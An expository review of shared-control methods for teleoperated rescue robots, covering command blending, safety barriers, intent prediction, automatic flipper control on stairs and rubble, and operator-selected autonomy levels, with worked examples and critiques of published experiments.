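Suppose a robot half a metre wide is two metres from the centre of a pillar 40 centimetres thick. To get past, it has to aim at least 13 degrees to one side. The operator misjudges the gap on the video and steers 10 degrees left, which would clip the pillar. The robot's own command is 25 degrees left. With α = 0.5, the result is

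0.5 × 10° + 0.5 × 25° = 17.5° left

and the robot clears the pillar by 15 centimetres. The operator chose the side and the robot corrected the angle, which is how blending should work.

Now suppose the operator steers 20 degrees left, while the robot has found a slightly shorter route on the other side and steers 20 degrees right. Either command would clear the pillar by 23 centimetres. Counting left as positive, the same weight gives

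0.5 × 20° + 0.5 × (−20°) = 0°

Averaging the two commands cancels their opposite turns. If both call for a speed of 0.4 metres a second, the average does too, so the robot drives straight at the pillar without slowing down.

| Robot's weight α | Direction of travel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20° left | Clears by 23 cm |
| 0.1 | 16° left | Clears by 10 cm |
| 0.3 | 8° left | Hits the pillar |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits the pillar |
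| 0.9 | 16° right | Clears by 10 cm |

Any weight between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to a collision if neither the operator nor the robot changes course. A small fixed weight doesn't solve the problem either. At α = 0.1 the robot avoids a collision in this second example, but in the first it would steer only 11.5 degrees left and clip the pillar. At α = 0.3 it would clear the pillar in the first example but crash in the second.

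In practice both commands change many times a second. The operator would probably see the pillar getting closer and steer harder, and the robot might switch to the left-hand route. But an operator watching delayed video has less time to react, and if the robot keeps pulling right, the joystick will seem faulty. This can also cause the conflict over control that the Idaho engineers saw when their robot reversed without warning.

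Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, traces the failure of linear blending to the assumption that the operator and the robot each have only one possible future. This is harmless in open ground, but an obstacle has safe directions on both sides and unsafe ones between them, so averaging two safe directions can produce an unsafe one. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proves that linear blending is suboptimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator.

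Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes for the robot and several for the operator, and picks the most probable combination, taking the obstacles into account. At the pillar, the robot's second-best route, on the left, fits the operator's command much better than its first choice does, so the robot goes left. Trautman supports the method with theorems and thought experiments, which establish that averaging can fail but not how often it would fail with a person at the joystick who can correct it.

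A less drastic fix is to change α where the route forks. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes software trained to give the human more authority there. The software represents each available route as a spread of likely directions and checks for more than one peak. When there are two peaks, as at the pillar, the operator decides. The robot can take a larger share of the steering again once only one route is left.

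### A safety limit on the mixed command

Another remedy is to mix the operator's and the robot's commands, then change the result only as much as safety requires. Engineers do this with a control barrier function, a formula for the robot's remaining safety margin. Its value is positive while the robot is far enough from an obstacle and zero at the edge of the forbidden area. At each step, the robot may use up only a fixed fraction of the remaining margin.

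Suppose the software checks ten times a second and lets the robot use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin between checks. With a metre of margin, the robot may come 10 centimetres closer before the next check. With 20 centimetres it may come 2 centimetres closer, and with none it may not approach at all. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the software picks the one closest to the command it received. If 20 centimetres remain and the command is to drive straight at the pillar at 0.4 metres a second, the software cuts the speed to 0.2. If the command is instead to drive at the same speed but at 60 degrees to the direction of the pillar, the gap closes at only 0.2 metres a second, so the software leaves the command unchanged.

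This resembles the Idaho guard, which also slowed the robot as the gap shrank, but the check takes place at a different point. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) put the barrier after the operator's and robot's commands are mixed, so it can catch two safe commands that add up to an unsafe one. If the software checked each command separately, both 20-degree turns would pass.

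A barrier doesn't determine which side of an obstacle the robot passes on. At the pillar, it would slow the robot almost to a stop, and the two turns would still cancel out. A barrier can also block a sensible command. In one of Trautman's examples, a robot faces a crowd waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear, and steers towards the gap that will open. A safeguard that ignores unsafe commands sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the moving crowd traps it.

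### Half the joystick effort, but no measured gain in safety

Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, combined blending with barriers on a 15-kilogram four-legged robot. Their software plans ten seconds ahead so that it can steer around obstacles, because a one-step barrier would limit the robot's forward speed but not its turning. It also predicts the operator's next commands, using a model of a person who wants to reach the target, avoid obstacles and push the joystick as little as possible, and it updates that model from the operator's actual joystick input.

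The robot's steering command had a weight of 0.3, which fell to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. The planner accounted for this weighting when it calculated its command. A strict barrier can leave the planner with no solution when the operator keeps driving at an obstacle, so the researchers used a soft barrier, which let the plan break the limit at a penalty. They therefore claim no guarantee against collisions.

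Ten people aged 18 to 36 drove the robot between ten upright cylinders in a laboratory, after practising in simulation. Each made two runs by hand and two with help, plus one run with ropes that the robot's laser could not detect. Nobody hit anything in any of the 50 runs.

| Average per run | By hand | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Operator effort (mean squared joystick command) | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| Share of time with the joystick pushed | 88% | 42% |
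| Completion time | 24.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle's centre | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |

With shared steering, effort fell by about 51%, and the difference in completion time was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The effort figure measures only joystick input, so it favors any robot that keeps walking when the operator lets go. The researchers did not use the NASA-TLX. In their own survey, participants rated the shared steering highly as assistance but found manual driving slightly easier to use. Nine of the ten said they would choose shared steering for an eight-hour day, though none had driven for more than a few minutes at a time.

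The robot's closest approach to an obstacle was 0.16 metres when the operator steered alone and 0.25 metres when the robot helped. Each figure comes from one moment in one run, so the difference is weak evidence of a safety gain. The distances were measured to the obstacles' centres, so the actual gaps were smaller, and a small error in the robot's estimated heading could shift the estimated position of an obstacle five metres away by about 15 centimetres. The averages in the table are practically identical. In both conditions, the robot typically came closer than the half-metre limit the barrier was supposed to enforce.

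The course may have been too easy to show a benefit. Operators stood beside the room with a clear view of the robot, which rescuers rarely have, and drove well without help. When Sambhus and colleagues simulated an operator whose commands were close to random, the robot reached its target in five of ten runs without help and in all ten with it. Operators relying on a poor camera picture fall somewhere between these two cases, and a test with them would be more useful to rescuers.

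### Predicting where the operator is heading

A barrier requires only the locations of the obstacles, but a robot that helps with the route also needs an estimate of where the operator wants to go. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) therefore divides shared control into estimating intent, planning a path and blending the commands.

If the possible destinations are known, the robot can estimate which one the operator is heading for by comparing the path so far with the best path to each. Dragan and Srinivasa's version assumes that if the path so far would be a long detour on the way to a destination, the operator is probably not heading there. Suppose two doors are each five metres from the starting point and equally likely at first. The operator has driven three metres and is now 2.2 metres from door A and 4 metres from door B. The total trip to A would be 0.2 metres longer than the direct route,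 and the trip to B would be 2 metres longer. If paths are scored by their length in metres, the formula weights the doors by e^−0.2 and e^−2, which makes door A about 86% likely.

A searcher often has no such list of destinations, because victims turn up along the way. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, designed their system for that case. The robot starts with a planned path to a final goal, such as a supply station, and follows it alone. When the operator sees something worth visiting, the following happens:

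1. The operator steers off the path. The robot follows the joystick as closely as it safely can.
2. The software works out the operator's recent direction of travel. Every half second, it decides whether this is a change of plan or just a small correction.
3. If it looks like a change of plan, the software draws a cone ahead of the robot to mark where the operator is probably going. The cone widens with distance because the prediction gets less certain.
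4. The software picks a clear point at the far end of the cone, plans a path to it and continues that path to the final goal.
5. The new path appears on the operator's map. If it looks right, the operator lets go of the joystick and the robot drives on.

Either the joystick or the planned path sets the robot's direction at any moment, so opposite turns by the operator and the robot cannot cancel out. The two share control through the plan, which changes as the operator drives. The operator has to check the new path before trusting it, which made trips slightly slower than manual driving in simulated runs on a map with round obstacles.

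Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a real wheeled robot with ten people, whose average age was 23. In the "search-and-rescue" task, each person used a camera image and a map to find and mark three cylinders and then drive to the goal. The area was about five by five metres, with foam boxes as obstacles. Everyone first drove manually with some help avoiding obstacles, then used two versions of the path prediction in random order, a learned one and a simpler one that replanned every half second whenever the operator intervened.

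With the learned version, people used the joystick for 52 seconds per run, compared with 57 for the simpler version and 130 for manual driving. The robot stayed further from obstacles with either version than with manual driving. Runs took 102 seconds with the learned version, 108 with the simpler one and 132 with manual driving, but these differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061).

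On the individual NASA-TLX scales, the learned version significantly reduced mental demand, effort and frustration compared with manual driving. The simpler version reduced mental, physical and time demands as well as effort. The two versions did not differ significantly on any scale. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the help made the task quick, whether it made the task easy, and whether they felt in control. Average ratings for both versions were above the midpoint on all three questions, with no significant difference between versions.

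This is more direct evidence on workload than the joystick counts, but participants had already encountered the same arrangements of cylinders when driving manually, so practice could explain some of the fall in effort and frustration. The comparison between the two versions is fairer. In that comparison, the learned version reduced joystick time by about a tenth, with no detectable change in workload.

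Zhang and colleagues also report that their method predicts poorly when operators back up, abruptly change their minds, or peek at a place before deciding whether to go there, all of which searchers do. The method relies on a map made beforehand, which a damaged building may no longer match.

### When the help pulls the other way

Three robot-arm studies from 2026 examine more closely help that opposes the operator. People stacked cups, put cubes in a basket or slotted test tubes into a rack. Because none of these was a rescue task, the results help explain how this kind of help works but don't show how a rescue crew would fare.

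Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, had 14 people share control of an arm with an AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Left to itself, the model succeeded in only 8% of attempts. When the operator touched the controls, one design averaged the two commands equally. A second, called takeover, gave the operator full control until they let go. A third set α according to how closely the two commands agreed in direction. The average NASA-TLX scores were:

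| Design | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Takeover | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Weight set by agreement | 31.1 | 41.2 |

In simulation, takeover reduced workload by about a third, but equal blending did not reduce it. Success with equal blending was 44%, no better than when operators drove alone. Zhou and colleagues suspect that one task kept workload high because the operator had to keep moving the arm in the opposite direction to the model, whose commands had equal weight. On the real arm, blending did reduce workload, so the same fixed weight can help or hinder depending on whether the robot's mistakes oppose the operator's commands.

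The agreement rule reduces the robot's share of control almost to zero when the two commands are opposite, but passing an obstacle on different sides is only a partial disagreement. If the operator and the robot steered 20 degrees to opposite sides of the pillar, both commands would still point mostly forward, and the rule would give the robot 99% of the control. The robot would pass safely, but on the side that the operator had rejected. If each steered 45 degrees away from the pillar, the rule would give each exactly half of the control, and the turns would cancel again. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both blending designs can cause the robot to hit obstacles in this way.

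Guler and colleagues tested their barrier with ten people and a virtual arm among obstacles. Blending without the barrier tended to increase collisions, and adding the barrier brought them back down. Participants had the fewest collisions with the barrier and no blending, although the researchers do not claim that these differences in collisions are statistically significant. When participants ranked the designs, one group preferred no help and another preferred blending with the barrier. Differences in their workload and control ratings were not significant.

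Robot assistance can increase an operator's mental workload at first, even when it doesn't mix the robot's commands with the operator's. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people in three groups of ten each operated a pair of robot arms. One group worked manually, and in the other two the robot sometimes took over one arm. On the first task, the manual group rated its mental workload at 4.3 out of 10, and the assisted groups rated theirs at 5.9 and 6.2. On the second, harder task, the ratings were closer, at 7.4 for the manual group and 7.9 and 8.0 for the assisted groups. The researchers attribute the early difference to learning how the robot intervened. People concentrating on the camera picture had missed the on-screen messages announcing a takeover, and some worked against the robot as a result.

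### Whether operators feel they are the ones steering

Psychologists call the feeling of causing a movement oneself a "sense of agency." None of these teams designed an experiment to measure it under blended steering, but several collected ratings or comments about control.

Some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study preferred timid help on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot make a mistake, users said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from its movements whether it was right. They objected partly to losing control and partly to being unable to predict what would happen next. Participants in Guler and colleagues' study also tended to report more control when blending came with a barrier than without one.

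In Liang and colleagues' study, the assisted groups rated their overall control at 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, even though the robot had at times taken full control of an arm. The manual group, who made every movement themselves, gave 5.8. Ratings of mastery followed the same order, so people may have been reporting how well the task was going. Each person also experienced only one condition, so they could not compare it with the others. Zhang and colleagues asked about feeling in control only after the two versions with path prediction, so their ratings cannot be compared with manual driving.

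An experienced operator may value control more than saving time. Zhou and colleagues also tested a man with quadriplegia who had long practice with robot arms. With help, he finished the real-arm tasks about 15% faster at the same success rate, yet he ranked driving alone first and rated it as less work. He had no training with the help and did not know which design he was using, so familiarity may explain some of this. The skilled teleoperators in the early Idaho test also chose to drive directly.

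Operators have more trouble telling how much of the steering is theirs with blending than with takeover, because the joystick always has some effect. In the first pillar example, an operator who steered 10 degrees left and saw the robot pass safely could reasonably believe that 10 degrees had been enough, and would clip the next pillar if the help were off. An experiment could test this by recording the difference between the commanded and actual directions, then asking operators after each obstacle how much of the turn was theirs. A few unannounced runs at α = 0 in a simulator would show whether they had come to depend on the robot's steering while thinking it was their own.

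## The Prague comparison of flipper control on stairs and rubble

The shared-control systems described so far help with a robot's speed and heading. A tracked robot with four flippers gives its driver four more things to control, and one badly set flipper can tip the robot over on a staircase. Engineers have been automating flippers since at least 2010, usually assuming that this makes the driver's work easier. Číhala, Pecka and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption at the Czech Technical University in Prague in *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?*, which compares six ways of controlling the flippers on one simulated robot. An experienced driver who moved every flipper by hand got the best score for ride quality.

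### How a robot with flippers climbs a staircase

Endo, Watanabe and Nagatani (2017), in *Stair Climbing Control for 4-DOF Tracked Vehicle Based on Internal Sensors*, divide the climb into three phases and identify the likeliest failure in each. Counting the approach, the robot goes through four:

1. The robot lines up at a right angle to the steps. A small error here becomes dangerous later, because a robot that climbs at an angle can tip sideways, slide or hit the wall.
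2. The front flippers rise and catch the edge of the first step while the tracks push from behind. The main danger is slipping. Endo and colleagues calculate the flipper angle at which the ridges on the track hook the edge best. If the friction coefficient between ridge and step is 0.5, the angle is about 63 degrees for a robot that is still level, before a small correction for the flipper's taper. The flipper then has to come down by one degree for every degree that the body tilts up. The rear flippers stay just above the floor, ready to catch the robot if it tips back.
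3. The body now lies at the same angle as the stairs, and the robot rests on several step edges at once. Slipping is less likely, but the robot can fall backwards, or sideways if it is crooked.
4. The robot's centre of mass passes the top edge. The body pivots forward and can slam onto the upper floor, so the front flippers reach ahead to soften the landing.

Endo and colleagues reverse the robot for the descent so that its heavier end stays uphill. The robot can slam down as it tips over the top edge and again when it leaves the lowest step.

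Falling backwards is a matter of geometry. Guarnieri, Debenest and colleagues, in *HELIOS Carrier*, show that a robot stays upright as long as its centre of mass is ahead of the lowest step edge that its tracks touch. The worst moment comes just after the back of the tracks leaves an edge, because the next edge is then a whole step further up. If the steps are a deep and b high, and the centre of mass sits halfway along the tracks at height h above their underside, the tracks need a length of at least

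B = 2√(a² + b²) + 2bh/a

On steps 27.5 centimetres deep and 16 centimetres high, a robot with a centre of mass 10 centimetres up needs tracks about 75 centimetres long. If a sensor mast or an arm raises the centre of mass to 35 centimetres, the required length grows to 104 centimetres. Flippers extended behind the robot supply the extra length on the stairs and fold away when the robot has to turn in a corridor.

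Guarnieri and colleagues used a flexible rubber tail for the same purpose. In a Tokyo subway station, their robot went down several floors while the operator commanded only forward or backward movement and concentrated on the sensor data.

### Six controls and a poor view

A driver without such help has to work two controls for the tracks and four for the flippers, and the correct flipper position keeps changing. On a steep slope, for example, lowering the front flippers keeps the robot from tipping back, but if they are still down when it drops onto the next step, they jam in the corner. Okada, Nagatani and colleagues (2010) observe in *Shared Autonomy System for Turning Tracked Vehicles on Rough Terrain* that working flippers by hand takes a highly skilled operator, particularly in teleoperation.

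The University of Minnesota's *Autonomous Stair Climbing* explains why the camera makes this worse. The picture shows a narrow view, arrives late, and blurs as the robot jolts. The tracks also slip on the step edges, so the robot may not be where the driver's last command should have put it.

Ferraz and Ventura (2009), in *Robust Autonomous Stair Climbing by a Tracked Robot Using Accelerometer Sensors*, measured how much the view matters. Their robot, RAPOSA, has one movable front section instead of four flippers. On the stairs, its software uses only an accelerometer, which measures how far the body tilts. The robot slows down and lowers its front as the slope gets steeper, and steers back if it leans to one side. At 35 degrees it stops until the front is low enough, and at 42 degrees it backs up.

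People with varying experience drove the same robot up three staircases, either watching it directly or using only its camera.

| Staircase | Software | Driver using the camera | Driver watching the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 11 steps | 130 s, 100% success | 110 s, 100% | 85 s, 100% |
| 32°, 10 steps | 100 s, 100% | 115 s, 97% | 90 s, 98% |
| 36°, 5 steps | 80 s, 97% | 95 s, 60% | 65 s, 95% |

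Drivers who could see the robot were the fastest on every staircase. On the steepest one, drivers with only the camera succeeded far less often, while the software did about as well as drivers with a direct view. Ferraz and Ventura say that drivers using the camera lost time by sending wrong commands, such as raising the front when they should have lowered it. Each figure comes from ten climbs, so a figure such as 97% cannot be a simple count of successes, and the paper does not explain how the percentages were calculated. The drop to 60% for drivers with only the camera is still large enough to take seriously.

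### From preset poses to automatic flippers

The simplest way to help the driver is to replace free movement of the flippers with a few preset poses, such as one for flat ground and one for climbing, which the driver selects with a button. Someone still has to notice when the pose should change, and the presets may not suit the obstacle.

Okada, Yoshida and colleagues (2011), in *Shared autonomy system for tracked vehicles on rough terrain*, fully automated the control of the flippers. Two or three laser scanners measured the ground near the robot, and software combined the scans into a three-dimensional model and set the flippers to match it. The operator only had to specify the direction of travel.

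Later planners moved each flipper separately, which helps when one side of the robot meets an obstacle before the other. In *Configuration-Space Flipper Planning on 3D Terrain*, Yuan, Xu and Schwertfeger (2019) got a small robot over a step that it met at angles of up to 30 degrees. At larger angles, a front flipper caught on the step. The robot needed a ready-made map of the obstacle and an external camera system to track its position, and a rescue crew would have neither.

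Other researchers have trained software to move the flippers. *Acquisition of Flipper Motion in Step-Climbing of Tracked Robot Using Reinforcement Learning* (Eto and Yamakawa, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *Autonomous State-Based Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots in Urban Environments* (Azayev and Zimmermann, 2022) combines hand-written flipper behaviours for each stage of an obstacle with a neural network trained to choose when to move from one to the next. The network worked on a real robot after training on a few minutes of human demonstrations in a simulator.

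A Czech and Canadian team used part of that system in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which one person supervised a team of robots underground. Rouček, Pecka and colleagues (2021) explain in *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* that controlling the flippers by hand would have overloaded this person, who also had to wait several seconds to see the result of each command. Their software kept the flippers folded on flat ground and moved them when a depth camera detected a rise or drop ahead. It pressed the flippers down gently until they met the ground, which was safer than relying on an imperfect map of the terrain. It also kept the robot from turning on stairs.

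The operator still decided whether the robot should use the stairs. In one run at an unfinished nuclear power plant in 2020, a robot stopped on each landing and waited for approval before continuing down. This suits a slow connection, because a robot can safely wait ten seconds on a landing but may not be able to halfway down a flight.

In another run, the motor controllers overloaded while the robot was climbing stairs, and the recovery software, written for an earlier round in mine tunnels, began restarting them. A restart on flat ground merely stops the robot, but here the back flippers were holding it in place, and when they lost power it tumbled to the bottom. Little broke, but the robot could no longer drive and was waving its flippers about, so the operator switched it off remotely.

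The robots also had routines that detected a dangerous tilt and stopped the robot or moved the flippers to steady it. Rouček and colleagues expected some false alarms, so they let the operator turn these protections off. However, an operator who sees a delayed picture may have trouble telling a false alarm from a real one.

### Six ways to drive the same robot

Most of this work takes the benefit to the driver for granted. Číhala and colleagues wanted to measure it, so they rebuilt representative methods on a simulated copy of their own robot, whose four flippers are also its only tracks. The course had 13 obstacles, including a staircase up and down, stacked and tilted pallets, and ramps. A driver controlled speed and heading throughout, and the methods differed in who or what set the flippers:

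- In continuous manual control, the driver moved the flippers freely with a game controller. One stick steered, and the other tilted whichever flippers the driver selected with the shoulder buttons.
- With manual presets, the driver chose among five flipper poses.
- A third method added an anti-stuck override to the manual presets.
- In the new semi-autonomous method, software moved the flippers, and the driver switched the front pair between two rules.
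- Azayev and Zimmermann's method had a neural network choose the preset poses, again with the anti-stuck override.
- In the last method, a neural network moved the flippers freely.

The first rule in the semi-autonomous method keeps the robot's underside off the ground:

θ̇ = p(d_d − d)

Here d is the smallest gap between the underside and the ground, d_d is the gap the robot should keep, and θ̇ is the speed at which the flippers turn. The constant p sets how strongly they react. Suppose the robot should keep a gap of 7.3 centimetres, which is what this robot has on flat ground, and p is 10 radians per second for each metre of error. If a pallet edge leaves a gap of only 2.3 centimetres, then

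θ̇ = 10 × (0.073 − 0.023) = 0.5 radians per second

The flippers push down at about 29 degrees a second and raise the body. They slow to 6 degrees a second when the gap reaches 6.3 centimetres and stop at 7.3. If the gap grows further, the speed becomes negative and the flippers lift again.

This rule always controls the rear flippers. For the front ones, the driver can switch to a second rule, which tilts them to match the steepest surface just ahead so that the robot meets an obstacle smoothly. So the only thing the driver has to decide about the flippers is whether the robot is about to meet an obstacle or is already on it.

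The anti-stuck override starts when the driver commands the robot forward but it doesn't move. All the flippers then push down, whatever pose the driver has chosen, until the robot lifts free. Unlike the Idaho robot's "get unstuck" routine, this override changes the robot's posture and leaves the direction of travel to the driver, so it has fewer ways to conflict with the driver's commands. However, once the robot is free, the flippers go back to their earlier pose, and the robot may settle onto the same obstacle and get stuck again. The researchers saw this on three obstacles.

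### How the two scores work

Traversal quality is the average of two scores between 0 and 1. One falls as shocks to the robot's body get stronger. The other is the gap under the body divided by the gap it should keep, so it is 0 when the underside touches the ground. The researchers split each obstacle into ten stretches so that one mistake at the start does not ruin the score for the whole crossing.

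Load is the total time the driver spends pressing controls, with simultaneous presses counted separately. Holding the steering stick for 20 seconds and a flipper control for five of those seconds gives a total of 25 seconds. The researchers then scale the total to between 0 and 1, using the least input that the obstacle required in driven runs as a reference. The published scaling formula would make the score fall as the driver presses more, but in the results a low score means a low load, so the formula is probably missing a subtraction from one.

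A method that failed to cross an obstacle got a quality of 0 and a load of 1 for it.

| Control of the flippers | Obstacles crossed | Quality | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous manual | 13 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Manual presets | 7 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Manual presets with anti-stuck | 13 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Semi-autonomous | 13 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Network choosing presets, with anti-stuck | 13 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
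| Network moving flippers freely | 6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The semi-autonomous method had about 5% lower quality than continuous manual control and about 28% lower load. Číhala and colleagues rightly present this as a good compromise. But manual presets with the anti-stuck override, which needed only five buttons and one rule for freeing the robot, provided most of the benefit. They came within 0.02 of the semi-autonomous method's quality at a slightly lower load.

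The driver's lead in quality also depends on how the two parts of the score are weighted. Continuous manual control scored higher than the semi-autonomous method for keeping the robot's underside clear of the ground (0.86 against 0.74), but lower for avoiding shocks (0.68 against 0.73). If clearance counted for less than about 30% of the total instead of half, the semi-autonomous method would come first. A crew worried about getting stuck would favour manual control, but a crew whose robot carries a delicate sensor might not.

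### Does unreliable automation save any effort?

Číhala and colleagues report from field experience that automatic flippers can be so unreliable that driving with them takes nearly as much effort as working the flippers by hand. If the flippers move too late at a pallet, the driver may have to back off, change the angle and try again. The driver no longer has to attend to the flippers but has to concentrate more on steering.

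The researchers also see this effect in their simulator results, where the network that moved the flippers freely had the highest load. That result is weak evidence for the effect, because the network failed on seven obstacles and each failure added a load of 1 regardless of what the driver had done. On the six obstacles it crossed, the network needed much less input from the driver than continuous manual control did, with an average load of 0.31 compared with 0.53.

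Penalising failures is reasonable, because a method that failed immediately would otherwise appear to need little effort from the driver. But the penalty hides how much input the driver gave during failed crossings, when they would have been compensating hardest. Reporting that input separately from the number of failures would settle the question for this course.

The network's failures may not be typical of its design either. Číhala and colleagues based it on a controller originally trained by reinforcement learning, but they trained their version on human demonstrations so that all the learned methods had the same training. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is weaker evidence of how the original controller would have performed.

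The Subterranean Challenge provides better evidence that bad automation makes work for operators, though it concerns route-finding rather than flippers. One robot in the power plant headed back towards base whenever its operator sent no new waypoint for 30 seconds, and commands took about 10 seconds to reach it. Rouček and colleagues write that in the earlier mine round the fully autonomous exploration conflicted with the operator's decisions, and that the operator did about 90% of the driving with waypoints and similar commands. Between two runs at the power plant, the team made the robots more cautious about debris. The robots then avoided almost all ground that was not flat, and the operator had to direct most of the next run.

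### One experienced driver with a good view

The result for continuous manual control shows that a person can handle all six controls, which many engineers had thought impossible. The game controller made the task slightly easier than it sounds because the driver could move several flippers at once, but only at the same speed.

The scores come from one experienced operator who did their best on every obstacle. The paper does not indicate how much the scores would vary from run to run, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.74 could be chance. The difference in load is larger and more believable. Inexperienced people who tried continuous manual control scored low on quality and high on load. The paper plots four such results but none for novices using the automated methods, although automation would probably help novices most.

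The driver also watched the robot from outside, as if standing behind it, which a rescuer at a control station can rarely do. Even from there, the robot's body always hid at least one flipper, and the researchers blame this for the rough ride under manual control. With only an onboard camera, the driver would see less of the flippers or none of them. Ferraz and Ventura's results on their steepest staircase suggest how much that could hurt manual control. Software that sets the flippers from its own sensors would not be affected, so repeating the Prague comparison with onboard cameras could well reverse the order of the top two methods.

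Like other input counts, time spent pressing controls does not measure the effort of watching. It also includes time on the steering stick, so a slow, easy crossing can score as more work than a quick, tense one. The researchers rejected heart rate because it responds too slowly to show the effect of a single obstacle, and they did not use the NASA-TLX.

### A controller that needs no map

The clearance rule has a weakness that may not show up in a simulator. A robot's sensors point ahead and don't cover the ground underneath it, so the software has to use measurements of that ground from a few moments earlier and estimate how far the robot has moved since. When the tracks slip or the body drops suddenly, the estimate drifts, and the flippers adjust to the wrong patch of ground.

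*Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, October 2026) describes SAS, a flipper controller that uses no map. One part measures the tilt of the robot's body and moves the flippers to level it. If the nose is too high, for example, the front flippers rise and the rear ones push down. The other part is an anti-stuck routine. If the driving software commands a speed above 10 centimetres a second and the robot's position has varied by less than 2 millimetres over the last half-second, all four flippers push down. If eight seconds of pushing don't free the robot, the flippers lift for two and a half seconds before pushing down again.

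The levelling and anti-stuck parts of SAS can command a flipper to move in opposite directions. When they do, SAS limits the anti-stuck command to half the levelling speed, so it can slow the levelling but not reverse it. Suppose levelling calls for raising a flipper at 40 degrees a second and the anti-stuck routine calls for lowering it at 115. SAS cuts the anti-stuck command to 20, so the flipper still rises at 20 degrees a second. A plain average of the two commands would lower it at about 37 degrees a second and tip the body further.

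Like SAS, an earlier controller described in *Semi-autonomous Flippers Control to Assist a Crawler Robot* (Michikawa and Matsuno, 2025) worked without terrain sensing. The operator set one target angle for all four flippers, and the controller limited the force of their motors so that the ground pushed each flipper into place. SAS adds the routine for getting unstuck, and Číhala and colleagues tested it far more widely, against two forms of manual control and 12 controllers that use maps. They ran each controller ten times over 12 simulated obstacles and ten times over a real pallet. The quality score now included the body's tilt as well as shocks and clearance, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2025.

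| Control of the flippers | Quality in simulation | Quality on the real pallet |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous manual | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Manual presets | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SAS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Best controller with a map | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| The 2025 clearance and obstacle rules | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The automatic controllers in the table used the robot's own sensors. The expert driver again watched from outside and again outperformed them all. On the real pallet, the presets did as well as free movement of the flippers.

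The researchers also tested every controller with a perfect map and position data. On the real pallet, the 2025 rules scored 0.53 for clearance with the perfect map and 0.32 with the robot's own map, which shows why the researchers were worried about maps. In simulation, though, using the robot's own sensors lowered the overall quality score by only 0.02 for both SAS and the best map-based controller. The drop for SAS came from its estimate of whether the robot was moving. The researchers cleared the map before each obstacle, so errors had little time to build up. A long drive through rubble would be harder on the controllers that depend on a map.

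Small differences in score on the real pallet are weak evidence that one controller is better than another. SAS scored 0.70 there with its own sensors and 0.68 with perfect position data, although the better data should, if anything, have raised its score. Scores therefore seem to vary between rides by about as much as SAS and the best map-based controller differ. SAS was clearly weak on clearance, where it scored 0.42 against 0.54 for the best controller using its own sensors. It cannot sense the ground ahead, so it can raise the body only once the obstacle is already underneath.

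The comparison cannot show which controllers would have left the robot permanently stuck, because whenever it stalled, the anti-stuck routine from SAS, one of the controllers being compared, took over the flippers until the robot moved again. In simulation, most of the map-based controllers needed this routine for between 7% and 15% of the distance over the obstacles, so their scores partly reflect SAS's control.

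Software also steered the robot at a constant speed in these runs, except when the expert drove by hand. That removes the driver's skill from the comparison between controllers, but it means nobody has measured whether SAS makes a driver's work easier. A robot that keeps its body level should give the driver a steadier picture. It may also lift itself without warning when it stalls, and a driver who sees the camera rise needs to know that the robot is trying to free itself.

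The most persuasive evidence for controlling the flippers without a map came from a demonstration with a log in tall grass. The laser could not penetrate the grass, so the log was missing from the map. A version of an earlier planner by Yuan and colleagues, the best map-based controller on the pallet, treated a gap in the grass as a drop and lowered the front flippers, which slid under the log and trapped the robot. Under SAS, the robot kept its usual posture and drove over the log. This was a single demonstration on an obstacle chosen because it would make mapping fail, and on the pallet the same planner had scored slightly higher than SAS. Číhala and colleagues propose a robot that uses its map when the map is reliable and SAS otherwise. Its driver would have to predict how two different controllers behave and know which one was moving the flippers.

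## The Birmingham experiments in which the operator chooses who drives

A simple button for switching controllers would avoid the problem of drivers not being able to tell which one is moving the flippers. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested a robot with two levels of autonomy and a joystick button to switch between them. At the lower level, teleoperation, the operator drives with the joystick. At the higher level, waypoint driving, the robot drives to a point that the operator clicks on a map. Only the operator can change the level, which is called human-initiative control.

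The button is useful if the person and the robot get into trouble at different times. When a laser returns false distances, the robot loses track of where it is, but the operator can still steer by the camera. When a team leader calls on the radio, the operator stops watching the picture, but the robot can carry on to the point on the map. Some invented numbers show the possible gain:

| Part of the run | Person drives | Robot drives |
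|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 100 s | 110 s |
| Noisy laser | 30 s | 80 s |
| Operator has a second job | 70 s | 40 s |
| Whole run | 200 s | 230 s |

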